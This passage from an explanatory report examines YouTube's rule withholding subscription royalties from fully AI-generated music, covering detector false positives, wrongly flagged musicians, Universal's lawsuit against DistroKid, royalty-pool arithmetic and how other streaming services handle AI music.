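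The result also depends heavily on the false positive rate. Deezer's method had a false positive rate of 5.6% on the pre-2010 recordings. At that rate, the second column would have 55,440 wrongly flagged human tracks, more than five times the number of correctly flagged AI tracks.

Dugelay and colleagues, who include two Deezer researchers, warn that a false positive can do "irreparable financial and reputational harm" to a musician. They advise using detection scores to support human reviewers rather than as the sole basis for automatic penalties. YouTube has not said whether a person checks a track before it stops earning subscription money.

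### A check of nine uploads

There is little public evidence of how YouTube's detection works in practice. On October 28, 2026, two weeks after YouTube Music began adding its AI labels, the website Token Runner checked nine official uploads by The Velvet Sundown, Breaking Rust and Xania Monet, three acts that the music press had reported as AI-made. The most popular, Breaking Rust's "Livin' on Borrowed Time", had 31.9 million views. None of the uploads had a label, according to Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026).

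These are among the best-known AI acts, so a working system might be expected to label them early. But Token Runner checked only YouTube's public web pages, without signing in, and did not open the YouTube Music app. YouTube had said that the labels would reach its main app later, and gave no date for completing the rollout. Token Runner also found no labelled song, so it could not confirm that its method would detect a label. The labels may have been present in the Music app, or YouTube may have identified the songs without yet displaying the result.

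The check also came more than five weeks before YouTube announced the payout rule, so it cannot show whether these songs still earn subscription money. A simple way to find out whether YouTube now recognizes them would be to repeat the check in the app and include at least one song known to have a label.

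## Correcting wrong classifications and preventing evasion

YouTube has not published an appeal process, or a deadline for correcting mistakes, for tracks that it wrongly treats as fully AI-generated and stops paying subscription money for. Boles and GeekRadar both noted this the day after the announcement. YouTube does describe a correction procedure for video creators, but it changes a label, not a royalty payment.

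### Two routes for corrections

When YouTube automatically labels a video as AI-generated, it notifies the uploader in YouTube Studio. To remove a wrong label, the uploader opens the video's attributes and selects No under "AI use". Some labels are permanent, including any that YouTube adds after a manual review.

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* limits the exception for C2PA metadata to fully generative content, but YouTube's help page applies it to any content with such metadata. The help page's wording could disadvantage a musician whose video contains one generated clip, because some editing programs also write C2PA metadata.

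Removing the label might not bring back any subscription money, and answering No cannot tell YouTube that a track is partly, not fully, AI-generated.

An independent artist has to ask the distributor for help with a track in the YouTube Music catalogue. If the artist chose the wrong option on the distributor's form, the distributor can presumably send YouTube a corrected declaration. Such mistakes may be common, because the choice used to have no financial consequences. *Understanding AI Usage Levels in Music Creation*, a guide from the distributor Offstep, said that all tracks could earn money regardless of AI use, though it warned that this might change.

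A corrected declaration may not be enough if the mistake came from YouTube's own detection, since YouTube has not said whether the declaration or the detection prevails. The artist might not know about the mistake until a royalty statement arrives. GeekRadar argued that a producer would need to know which recording YouTube had reclassified and why.

A copyright dispute shows how badly a YouTube appeal can go. In October 2026 Media Nov Records claimed to own Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected two appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. The dispute did not involve an AI label, and YouTube may handle royalty appeals differently.

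### Musicians wrongly flagged

The payout rule is too new to have produced well-documented mistakes, but musicians have already had trouble with similar checks elsewhere.

In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the American metalcore band Zao, a customer for more than ten years, had used generative AI on its new EP, *Pillars*. The band made its recording project public, but at first could not reach anyone at TuneCore to explain the situation, and considered releasing the EP only on vinyl. TuneCore resolved the problem after the band's public complaint attracted attention, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese article on musicians accused of using AI.

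TuneCore also held up an album by the Jamaican dancehall veteran Papa Michigan because of one song. It told him that its reviewers had found "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools" trained on improperly licensed data. Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026) reports that he replied that the song was an entirely human studio recording and asked for a human moderator. He eventually removed the song so the album could come out on August 14.

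TuneCore has a stricter rule than YouTube. Its parent company, Believe, announced in April that it would block music made with unlicensed generators, and even partial use of one can make a track ineligible. A track that TuneCore rejects could therefore still qualify for YouTube's subscription pool.

In China, a producer known as 海鲜面 (Haixianmian) complained in September that QQ Music had labelled several songs as AI, including one written in 2016. The producer uses VOCALOID, software that sings the notes and words a user enters. For some of the songs, QQ Music asked for more proof even after receiving the separate parts.

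In June, André Grafert, a German musician who records as Coloured Tears, released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man. He said he had used no generative AI, but the online detector SubmitHub flagged all 23 as AI-generated. The publicity agency that ran the test then checked the band's own recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub flagged seven of them when it analyzed YouTube links, but classified the same seven as human when it used Spotify's audio. The company said low-quality YouTube files could cause mistakes. An artist who gets a surprising result should therefore first ask for a new test on the best available file.

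Other explanations concern the music itself. Boisvert (2026) reports in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that electronic music attracts the most false flags, and that drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals are among the likely triggers. Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, advises producers to check for perfectly timed drums and heavy Auto-Tune. This may help with some detectors, but it should help less with one like Deezer's, which looks for traces of a generator's decoder. Musicians in some genres would also have to avoid the sounds that define their genre.

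None of these accounts gives a figure for lost income or a precise time from flag to correction. Lost exposure is especially hard to measure because, as 凤凰网 points out, musicians may not know that a service has stopped recommending a song and can rarely show that a particular flag caused a fall in plays. Income lost through a mistake under YouTube's payout rule should be easier to calculate, because YouTube knows how often subscribers played the track while it was excluded. It is unknown whether YouTube would pay the missing money afterwards.

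### Evidence of human work

Mullings recommends sending the distributor either video evidence, detailed screenshots of the recording software or the raw stems (the separate parts of a recording), though each kind of evidence has limits.

| Evidence | What it helps to show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Session files, with takes, edits and effects | How the artist built the track | That every imported sound is human-made |
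| Separate recorded parts | Which voices and instruments are in the finished track | That a person performed them, since software can split a generated song into parts |
| Dated drafts | That a version existed by a certain date, if the date is reliable | That the released recording developed from the draft without a generator |
| Video of a performance | That the artist can perform the song | That the same performance is on the recording, unless the two match closely |

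Drafts can be misleading evidence of how a recording was made, which matters for YouTube's rule. A songwriter might record a genuine demo on guitar and give it to a generator, which produces a new version with none of the original audio. The demo proves that a person wrote the song, but the released recording may still be fully AI-generated.

A singer's false starts, discarded takes and background noise are usually more convincing evidence that a song isn't AI-generated than polished parts are, because they are harder to fake, although a determined person could generate those too. For an old song, a reliable release date can be enough, since a recording published in 1985 cannot have come from Suno.

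How much an artist has to prove depends on the rule. TuneCore's policy required Papa Michigan to show that no part of the song came from an unlicensed generator. Under YouTube's rules, a singer with a generated backing track should need to prove only that the singing is human. An unedited vocal take that lines up with the voice on the finished track would be good evidence, even if everything else came from Suno.

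Records of how a song was made can settle a dispute. After listeners accused the Chinese songwriter 乐小君 (Le Xiaojun) of using AI for an arrangement, the songwriter published a 24-minute video showing the project and its separate MIDI parts, which store notes, not sound. The accusers withdrew the claim and apologized. But not everyone keeps such files, and a musician without a label or a following may struggle to get anyone to look at them.

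A proposed Chinese standard would let services say when they are unsure how to classify a track. Li Xiaoying, a professor at the Communication University of China, suggests three categories for AI music: partly generated, fully generated and undetermined. The standard would also record AI use at each stage, from lyrics to mastering. If YouTube had an "undetermined" category, it could set aside a track's subscription money while it asked for evidence, then pay the artist in full if the track qualified.

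### Why uploaders might cheat

The incentive to misdeclare fully AI-generated tracks grows with the number of tracks someone has. One obscure song may earn almost nothing from subscriptions, but someone with thousands of tracks loses subscription income on every one by declaring them honestly.

Uploaders may find it safer to change a track than to lie about it. Boles expects some to add a human vocal or a sampled instrument. Adding a sample takes almost no work, such as dropping a ready-made recording of a real drum into the generated song. If YouTube accepts any human-made part, the uploader could then truthfully disclose the track as partly AI-generated, and a penalty for false disclosure would not apply.

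Distributors can catch some false declarations before delivery. Offstep warns artists that it may compare their answers with the results of automated checks. These checks can detect a fully generated song that was declared human-made, but they are much less useful for judging whether a song includes a token human performance, such as a tambourine part.

YouTube could ask for the original recordings behind the tracks that earn the most. Since payouts depend on listening, a few hundred checks might cover a large share of the money. An uploader could still avoid these checks by spreading plays over thousands of tracks. But someone working on that scale would be tempted to reuse one drum sample in every song, which software that matches recordings could look for.

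A stricter definition, such as ARIA's, would remove the loophole more directly, because adding a tambourine part would not compensate for a generated lead vocal. But under that definition, musicians who make substantial contributions of their own could also lose money.

Penalties are easier to apply to a single channel than to a distributor. If YouTube cut off a large distributor because some customers lied, many honest musicians would lose access to YouTube Music. YouTube would do better to press the distributor to check uploads and deal with the customers who lied, which is also what the largest record company wants.

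### Universal's lawsuit against DistroKid

Universal Music Group sued DistroKid in a federal court in Delaware on September 15, 2026, calling the company an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of all new music worldwide, for more than four million artists. In an industry group's sample of 1,551 AI-made tracks from early 2026, 75.8% came through DistroKid, but the sample covered only tracks submitted to the group's charts, so it may not represent AI music in general.

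Boles (2026), in *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*, describes two main claims:

- Copyright infringement: Universal says DistroKid distributed unauthorized sped-up and slowed-down versions of its recordings. It also says DistroKid kept sending tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights.
- Deceptive practices: Universal says DistroKid presents itself as an ally against AI "slop" while flooding services with it, which takes streams and money from legitimate artists.

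Universal says the suit "is not about" clearly labeled AI music. The infringement claim could succeed even if none of the altered recordings involved a music generator.

The complaint lists 1,000 recordings, which Universal calls "the tip of the iceberg". US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total for 1,000 works could range from $750,000 to $150 million. Universal could instead seek its actual losses and DistroKid's profits.

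After the suit began, DistroKid removed what it called a small number of recordings in response to Universal's allegations. Several independent musicians said they lost legitimate songs without warning. One, McGwire, lost six songs, including a cover he said he had licensed. DistroKid had removed another for allegedly sampling a song that, he said, came out two years after his own. There is no evidence that an AI detector caused these removals, according to 中央社's *真人寫的歌也被下架？* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge. But the removals do suggest that legal pressure on a distributor can hurt musicians who have done nothing wrong.

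On December 4, the day of YouTube's announcement, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong". It said Universal had identified only five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services had not flagged.

DistroKid also argued that it has no reason to welcome abuse, because it charges a flat fee and earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more music. This is true of existing customers, but DistroKid still earns a fee when someone signs up to distribute generated songs.

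DistroKid also argues that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded music market, would gain more than a distributor from inflated streams. That is doubtful where services divide a fixed pool of money, since fake plays of other people's tracks would reduce Universal's share. DistroKid's stronger argument is that Universal's own distribution businesses, including CD Baby and FUGA, would face the same objections. If the court required distributors to do more checking, Universal would have to meet that standard too.

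Universal's response is due on January 15, 2027, and DistroKid's next brief is due on February 5. At this stage, a court normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether the conduct described would break the law, so it is unlikely to decide how well DistroKid's filters work or whether five examples are too few.

If the judge lets the claims proceed, Universal's lawyers could obtain DistroKid's takedown records and information about its detection tools. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony are already seeking data for their separate case against Suno on how much AI music DistroKid delivers. If the judge dismisses the claims, other distributors are likely to see the decision as a limit on what record labels can demand of them.

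A ruling on DistroKid's motion could clarify what a distributor must do once it knows it lacks the rights to a track, and when its promises about fighting AI slop become deceptive. The ruling probably would not require distributors to test every upload for AI, and it would not decide which tracks YouTube has to pay for. A settlement would leave these questions open. Universal and two other companies sued Believe and TuneCore for copyright infringement in 2024, seeking at least $500 million, and settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms.

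## Dividing the subscription money

When YouTube excludes a track from subscription payouts, its owner stops earning from subscribers' plays. Other musicians gain only if YouTube shares the withheld money among them. YouTube has indicated that it will, but has not published the calculation. The amount is probably small relative to the number of AI uploads, because those tracks get few plays.

### How YouTube divides the pool

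Music streaming services usually divide subscription money in proportion to listening, a method known as pro rata:

*payment = subscription pool × (rights holder's streams ÷ all streams counted)*

Every subscriber's fee goes into the same pool. If a subscriber plays only one folk singer, the singer gets a share based on everyone's listening, not that subscriber's whole fee. When extra streams reduce everyone else's share, the industry calls this dilution.

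YouTube uses a version of this method. In its explanation of Premium reports, YouTube describes two pools, one for music partners such as labels and distributors, and one for everyone else. It divides the music pool by views, so a view of a two-minute song counts as much as a view of a ten-minute one. It divides the other pool by watch time. The explanation still calls the service YouTube Red, a name YouTube dropped in 2018, so some details may have changed.

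Google's *System-Managed Reports* defines the figures that partners see in their monthly statements. The definitions do not add up to a complete formula, but they suggest these steps for a record label:

1. YouTube takes a month's subscription revenue in one country and works out how much of the activity there was music.
2. It divides the label's views by the views of all its music partners. The label's views include Art Tracks, official videos and other people's uploads that contain its recordings.
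3. It applies the label's revenue-sharing rate.
4. It compares the result with an amount based on a minimum payment per subscriber, and pays whichever is larger.

The contracts that set these rates and minimums are private. YouTube tells musicians only that most of the membership revenue goes to creators. The distributor TuneCore tells its customers that they get a proportionate share of each month's subscription revenue, under the terms of its agreement with YouTube, and that this share usually excludes streams during a subscriber's free trial. Independent musicians therefore cannot recalculate the payments they receive.

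Music publishers, who represent songwriters, receive their own subscription statements, according to Google's *Financial Reports for Subscriptions*. If someone uses a generator to make a new recording of an existing song, the recording may be fully AI-generated even though a person wrote the composition. YouTube has said that it will exclude the "track", but not whether it will also exclude the songwriter's share.

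### A worked example

Suppose the music pool for one month is $1,000,000 and subscribers play 100 million streams, including 3 million of fully AI-generated tracks. Each stream earns $0.01, so an independent artist with 100,000 streams gets $1,000, before any distributor's fee. The owners of the AI tracks together get $30,000.

YouTube could stop paying that $30,000 in two ways. It could remove the 3 million streams from the count and divide the whole pool among the other 97 million. Or it could leave the 3 million in the count, pay nothing for them and keep the $30,000.

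| | Before the exclusion | YouTube shares out the withheld money | YouTube keeps the withheld money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams counted | 100 million | 97 million | 100 million |
| Rate per stream | $0.0100 | $0.0103 | $0.0100 |
| Artist with 100,000 streams | $1,000 | $1,031 | $1,000 |
| Owners of fully AI-generated tracks | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Withheld money kept by YouTube | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |

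YouTube has committed, at least in principle, to sharing out the money. Diab wrote that the exclusion "keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists". That would be false if YouTube kept the $30,000, because human artists would get $970,000 both before and after the change. But "more" need not mean all of the $30,000, and Diab gave no formula or date. GeekRadar also noted that the exact effect on individual royalty statements was unclear from the announcement.

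Labels may be able to check whether YouTube shares out the money. Their monthly reports include the total number of subscription views for all of YouTube's music partners, which has to fall if it does. But normal monthly changes in listening could easily hide a drop of 3% or less. YouTube could settle the matter by reporting the excluded views separately.

If AI tracks account for a fraction *s* of the streams, removing them raises everyone else's pay by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). Human artists would earn about 1% more if the AI share were 1%, and about 11% more if it were 10%. These figures assume that YouTube finds every AI track. If it found only half of the 3 million AI streams in the example, the artist would get $1,015.

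The money goes to rights holders in proportion to their plays, so those who already earn the most receive most of it. A company with 35% of the human streams would receive $10,500 of the $30,000. Its artists' share of that would depend on their contracts.

A wrong classification hurts the excluded artist far more than it helps any other artist. If YouTube mistakenly excluded one artist with 100,000 streams, that artist would lose the full $1,031, while every other artist with the same number of streams would gain about $1. The artists who benefit would have no reason to notice the mistake.

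YouTube already has ways to correct payment mistakes. Google's report definitions include back payments for money withheld during ownership disputes, and corrections for technical or data errors, which can add or deduct money. But if YouTube has already shared out a month's pool, it would have to pay a wrongly excluded artist from its own funds or take money back from everyone else, and it has not said that it would do either.

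It is unclear whether YouTube would treat a three-hour mix of generated piano study music on an ordinary video channel as a "track" under the new rule. If the uploader is not a music partner, the video presumably earns from the second pool, by watch time. If YouTube did count the mix as a track, and shared the money within that pool, the gain would go to other video creators, such as cooking channels, rather than to musicians.

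### How much money is at stake

YouTube has not published the size of its music subscription pool. Its total of more than $8 billion in royalties for the year to June 2025 includes advertising money. For comparison, Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide. YouTube's total also covers a period that ended almost a year and a half before the payout rule, so it is weak evidence of the effect of recent AI uploads.

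Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, said on October 28, 2026, that YouTube Music and YouTube Premium together had more than 150 million subscribers, Boles reported. An earlier count was 125 million. Both numbers include people on free trials, so multiplying them by the subscription price would overstate revenue. Premium subscribers also pay for ad-free videos of every kind, and only part of their fee goes to music.

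For every $1 billion in subscription royalties, AI tracks would receive $30 million if they had 3% of the streams, or $5 million if they had 0.5%.

AI music can take money from human artists without yet affecting them significantly, as Diab maintained, if its share of listening is small. At 1% of streams, AI tracks would cost an artist about $10 for every $1,000, which few artists would notice on a royalty statement. The record industry may have been more worried that this share would grow. Industry executives had lobbied YouTube for months to exclude fully AI-generated songs from subscription payouts, as Constantin reported, and pressed Spotify to do the same.

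Diab has described the effect as not significant. There is no other public indication of how much YouTube's own artists have lost, so the best evidence on the likely amount comes from smaller services.

### Deliveries, listening and fraud

The most striking figures about AI music are shares of the tracks that distributors deliver. Tidal, which is about to ban fully AI-generated music, reported that 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days were wholly AI-made. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the daily share at Deezer, which labels such tracks, passed half for the first time in July 2026. YouTube probably receives a similar mix, because distributors usually send the same releases to many services.

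The Korean article *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* (송, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day by October, but that they made up only 1–3% of listening. At Apple Music, their share of listening was below 0.5%.

There are two reasons for the gap. First, the delivery figures compare AI tracks only with other new tracks, but people also listen to decades of older music. Even if new AI songs were as popular as new human ones, their share of listening would be much smaller than their share of deliveries. Second, AI songs seem to attract few listeners, and tracks with no plays earn nothing from the subscription pool. According to Belfiore, Deezer announced in July that it would delete tracks that nobody had played for months, along with tracks linked to fraud.

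Playlist counts can also mislead. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), written for Deezer, reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while the company's internal data showed that 57% of people had some. Someone with one AI song among 500 counts toward the 57%. The figure shows that many people come across AI music without realizing it, but not how often they play it.

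Some of the remaining listening is fake. Streaming fraud can be profitable because a pro rata pool may pay out much more for an account's plays than its owner paid in. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on services that included YouTube Music. They said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, Smith once calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily streams. That many plays of one song would attract attention, so the scheme needed a huge catalogue, which a music generator can supply cheaply.

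Deezer said in January 2026 that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. It does not pay royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects. If that percentage still held in October, and the 1–3% included fake plays, people hearing AI music would make up only about 0.15–0.45% of listening on Deezer.

For each percentage, the table shows how much more an artist who earns $1,000 from the pool would get if AI tracks had that share of the paid streams and the service removed those tracks.

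| What the figure measures | AI share | Extra pay for the artist |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks delivered to Tidal over 90 days | 43% | $754 |
| Listening on Deezer | 1–3% | $10–$31 |
| Listening on Deezer, without the fraudulent streams | about 0.15–0.45% | about $2–$5 |

Someone who mistook Tidal's 43% for a share of listening would therefore overestimate the loss by a factor of at least 24, and perhaps more than 150.

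Much of the possible gain in the last two rows comes from catching fraud, which a service can do without banning or excluding AI music. Suppose 2.55 million of the 3 million AI streams in the earlier example were fake. If YouTube caught them all and took them out of the count, the artist's $1,000 would rise to $1,026. Excluding the remaining 450,000 streams would add only about $5.

YouTube makes deductions for what it calls spam in its reports, but it has not said how many fake music streams it finds. If it misses many, the payout rule will be worth more to musicians. Under the rule, YouTube does not need to prove that a listener is a bot, because a track that earns nothing from subscriptions also earns nothing from fake plays by subscribers. A fraudster could still play tracks that YouTube had failed to identify as AI-generated, or tracks with a token human part.

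Deezer's figures may not apply directly to YouTube. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations since it launched its detection tool. This should reduce how often people play them. YouTube only began to limit low-quality AI music in 2026 and still allows other AI songs to spread, so AI music's share of listening could well be higher there. A few AI songs have also become popular on YouTube, including the Breaking Rust track with 31.9 million views.

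Deezer's percentages also depend on its own detector. The company says it filters out 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). But human-made music wrongly flagged as AI could inflate its estimate of AI listening. If such music accounted for 0.5% of all listening, it would make up half of a reported 1% share.

### What fully AI-generated tracks can still earn from advertising

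Ad revenue on a normal video comes from the ads shown with that video, so paying the owner of a generated song does not directly reduce what another musician's video earns. The generated song may still draw viewers away from that musician's video.

However, YouTube also pools some advertising money. Google's report definitions describe an ad-supported audio tier in which YouTube calculates each partner's share as its plays divided by all plays. The partner receives the larger of its share of the net advertising revenue and an amount based on a minimum payment per play. When the revenue share is larger, extra plays of AI tracks reduce everyone else's income, as they do in the subscription pool. When the minimum applies, YouTube presumably bears the extra cost.

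The definitions also list a monthly pool for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, and a figure for market share. Flynn reported Diab's explanation that fully AI-generated music "can't draw from the shared pool that pays human artists". This explanation applies to the subscription pool, and YouTube has not said that it will remove AI tracks from the Shorts pool or the market share calculation.

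Subscribers' plays were probably worth more than plays supported by ads. In its old explanation of the two pools, YouTube said that a Premium member would generate more money for creators than a typical viewer who watches ads. Someone with thousands of generated tracks may therefore lose much of their income even if every track remains eligible for ad revenue.

Many of those tracks may become ineligible. A channel that posts 50 almost identical generated sleep tracks every day would have a problem under the Partner Program's policy on "inauthentic content", which YouTube renamed and clarified in July 2025.

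Houghton lists a ban on "generic" content among the program's rules, but this ban is harder to apply to a single song. A competent AI-generated country ballad may resemble thousands of others, but so do many ballads that people write. If YouTube read the word strictly, very little generated music would earn ad money. If it focused on bulk uploads, someone who released one generated album a year could keep the ad income.

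These rules can also apply to music made without AI. A pianist who uploaded the same recorded loop under 50 titles could lose ad revenue.

Advertising and subscription income have so far been tied together for video creators. According to YouTube, to earn Premium revenue from long videos, a creator has to accept the terms that also cover advertisements and turn those advertisements on. YouTube will now have to separate the two kinds of income for a channel with fully AI-generated songs, paying for plays by free viewers but not for plays by subscribers.

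It is less clear how the rules on inauthentic content apply to songs that distributors deliver to YouTube Music. These songs earn money under the distributor's contract, and the musician may not have a channel in the Partner Program. If YouTube checked only channels, someone could move a mass-produced catalogue to a distributor and keep collecting ad revenue from listeners on the free service.

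## Choosing between banning, not paying, hiding and labelling

A streaming service that finds an AI-generated track can label it, let listeners filter it out, recommend it less, withhold its royalties or remove it. YouTube has chosen a mixture of labelling, recommending less and withholding some royalties. Tidal, a far smaller service, will start deleting fully AI-generated tracks on December 9.

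### What each measure does

Labelling is the mildest measure. The song keeps its income and its place in search results, and listeners can decide for themselves. The main danger is that some AI tracks will be missed, because once some songs carry an AI label, people may assume that the rest are human-made. *AI-generated artists still get millions of plays on streaming services* (Marshall, 2026) describes a leaked record company report on major AI artists who still had no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube. A false label can damage a musician's reputation, but the song keeps earning while the musician tries to get the label corrected.

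A filter lets people act on the label. Subscribers to Tidal can switch off AI-labelled recordings, which then won't play and soon disappear from their recommendations, according to Tidal's *AI Policy*. People who enjoy AI music can still hear it, but the filter doesn't help people who never open the settings. False positives do more damage with a filter than with a label alone, because a mistaken label hides a singer's songs from every listener who has switched the filter on.

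When a service recommends a track less often, the change affects everyone, whatever their settings, although people can still search for the song. This mainly hurts new acts, because few people know to search for them. When Spotify announced such a measure in August, the blogger Ben Geudens objected that an informational label had become "an input into deciding who gets an audience". He argued in *Music platforms are betting on human slop* (Geudens, 2026) that services already know how to punish spam and bad music, and that excluding AI artists protects a class of producers rather than listeners' taste.

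Withholding royalties weakens the incentive to upload thousands of tracks and can leave more money for other artists. But the tracks still clutter search results, and their owners may earn money from other services. Removing the tracks gets rid of the clutter, but it also takes songs away from people who like them. If a service removes a musician's work by mistake, the musician loses both listeners and income.

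For both hiding and not paying, false positives do the most harm, but mistakes about pay are easier to repair. Suppose a singer gets 100,000 subscriber plays a month, worth $1,000, and half of them come from recommendations. If the service wrongly withheld royalties for three months, the singer would lose $3,000, which the service could calculate and pay back. If it wrongly stopped recommending the songs for three months, the singer would lose less money, $1,500, but would also lose 150,000 plays and any fans they might have brought, and might never find out why.

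### What the services have chosen

The table shows the main policies as of early December 2026.

| Service | Labels and filters | Recommendations | Royalties | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Tags from labels and distributors; visible label announced for 2026 | No general limit reported | No general exclusion reported | No general ban reported |
| Spotify | Badges for AI artist identities; voluntary credits for AI use in songs | Excludes slop, spam and, by default, artists with the badge | Paid on genuine plays of tracks that reach 1,000 streams | Serious or repeated rule violations, including spam |
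| Deezer | Labels fully AI-generated tracks; option to hide them from search due by the end of 2026 | Excludes fully AI-generated tracks | Withheld for fraudulent streams | Tracks with no plays for months or links to fraud |
| YouTube | Labels songs made primarily with AI; filter in development | Recommends low-quality AI music less | No subscription money for fully AI-generated tracks; ad revenue possible | Not merely for being AI-generated |
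| Tidal | Labels fully AI-generated tracks; listeners can switch them off | Follow the listener's setting | None for fully AI-generated tracks | All fully AI-generated tracks, from December 9 |
| Bandcamp | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Music made wholly or substantially by AI |

YouTube is stricter than Deezer about subscription money but more lenient about recommendations. Deezer keeps every track it identifies as fully AI-generated out of its recommendations, but withholds royalties only for plays it considers fraudulent. A fully AI-generated song that people seek out can therefore earn royalties on Deezer. On YouTube, the same song could appear in recommendations but would earn nothing from subscribers' plays.

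Apple Music introduced its AI tags earlier in 2026. The tags depend on suppliers disclosing AI use, not on detection, as Giella (2026) noted in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, so a supplier who conceals AI use can avoid a tag. Apple said in August that it would add a visible label later in the year, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026). The same article reports that YouTube's filter would let listeners exclude AI music altogether.

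Qobuz and Amazon Music have less detailed policies. Qobuz labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations. Giella reports that Amazon Music has systems against deception, spam and impersonation but no other explicit AI music policy.

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has the broadest ban. Since January it has prohibited music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026). "Substantial part" could cover a song with a human singer and an entirely generated backing, which YouTube would still pay for. Bandcamp asks users to report suspected AI music for review. Lawyers at the firm CMS see this reliance on users as a notable limitation, since listeners can rarely recognize fully AI-generated tracks by ear. A ban enforced this way could miss much AI music and still lead to complaints about human musicians.

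### Why Tidal moved to a ban

Tidal first tried milder measures, announcing on June 29 that it would label fully AI-generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them. The policy took effect on July 15. Tidal's editor-in-chief, Tony Gervino, wrote that many subscribers did not want to come across such music, according to The Next Web (2026).

Tidal announced the ban on November 24. Its music lead, Robert Andersen, said that tagging and demonetizing AI tracks had not been enough. After Tidal stopped paying for AI tracks, they made up 43% of its deliveries over a 90-day period, and on November 6 the share passed 60%. These figures cannot show whether even more would have arrived if Tidal had kept paying.

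Tidal's experience is also weak evidence of what will happen at YouTube. Uploaders who earn nothing on Tidal have little reason to leave it off the list of services their distributor sends music to. Losing subscription money from YouTube, a much larger source of royalties, might discourage more uploaders.

Tidal's subscribers will lose little from the ban. About 27 million tracks already carry Tidal's AI tag, and 96% of them had no plays in the previous three months, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026). Roughly 1.1 million were played. Andersen expects to delete about 29 million tracks by the new year and to reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day after that. Nobody has explained the difference between the 27 million and the 29 million.

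Boles argued that detection errors are the ban's main drawback. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive has put its false positive rate below 0.02%. The 27 million tagged tracks are reportedly 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, which implies a total of about 430 million. If about 400 million of those are human-made, then at an error rate of 0.02%, about 80,000 human tracks would be among those Tidal plans to delete, and Tidal would wrongly reject about 20 new tracks a day. The real numbers could be lower, or higher if the detector performs poorly on unusual recordings, as several others did in tests by Liu and colleagues.

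Those tests also cast doubt on Andersen's prediction that AI music will be completely gone by the new year, because Ircam Amplify's detector missed most AI tracks after MP3 compression. Tidal may use a newer version of the detector, but a ban can still remove only the tracks that a service finds or distributors declare.

An artist whose track Tidal has wrongly labelled can appeal through a support form. Boles found no report of an appeal process for the ban. Tidal might use the same form for bans, but it offers the form to artists who "did not use AI to create the recording". A singer with a generated backing track could not truthfully say that, even though Tidal allows partly AI-generated music.

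Before the ban, Tidal said it acted only against fully AI-generated recordings because detection was limited and risked false positives. It planned to extend its measures to "substantially AI-generated" recordings as detection improved. If it extended the ban in the same way, it would have to judge how much human work is enough for a recording to be allowed, which YouTube's rule mostly avoids.

### Spotify's focus on spam and identity

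Spotify puts less weight on how a song was made. On October 20 it said it had taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations during 2026. It also said it had removed more than 75 million tracks for "serious or repeated violations of our rules" (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). People can break the rules with human-made music too, although that headline suggests that all the removed tracks were AI-generated.

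The 75 million may not be a new total either. In September 2025, Spotify had reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks. This time it did not say what period the figure covered, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

Spotify combines listeners' reactions, upload patterns, metadata and results from several outside AI detectors to find slop and spam. In a statement quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), Spotify acknowledged that AI detection has limitations and will get harder. Using several signals should protect musicians from a single detector's mistake, but an experimental recording by a human could still look like slop if most listeners skip it.

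In September, Spotify began adding an "AI Persona" badge to the profiles of artists whose public identity appears to be a photorealistic AI creation. Spotify does not recommend their music by default, though listeners who follow one of these artists may still see it. Artists can declare themselves AI Personas, and Spotify also reviews profiles with larger audiences. It notifies artists when it adds a badge and lets them appeal.

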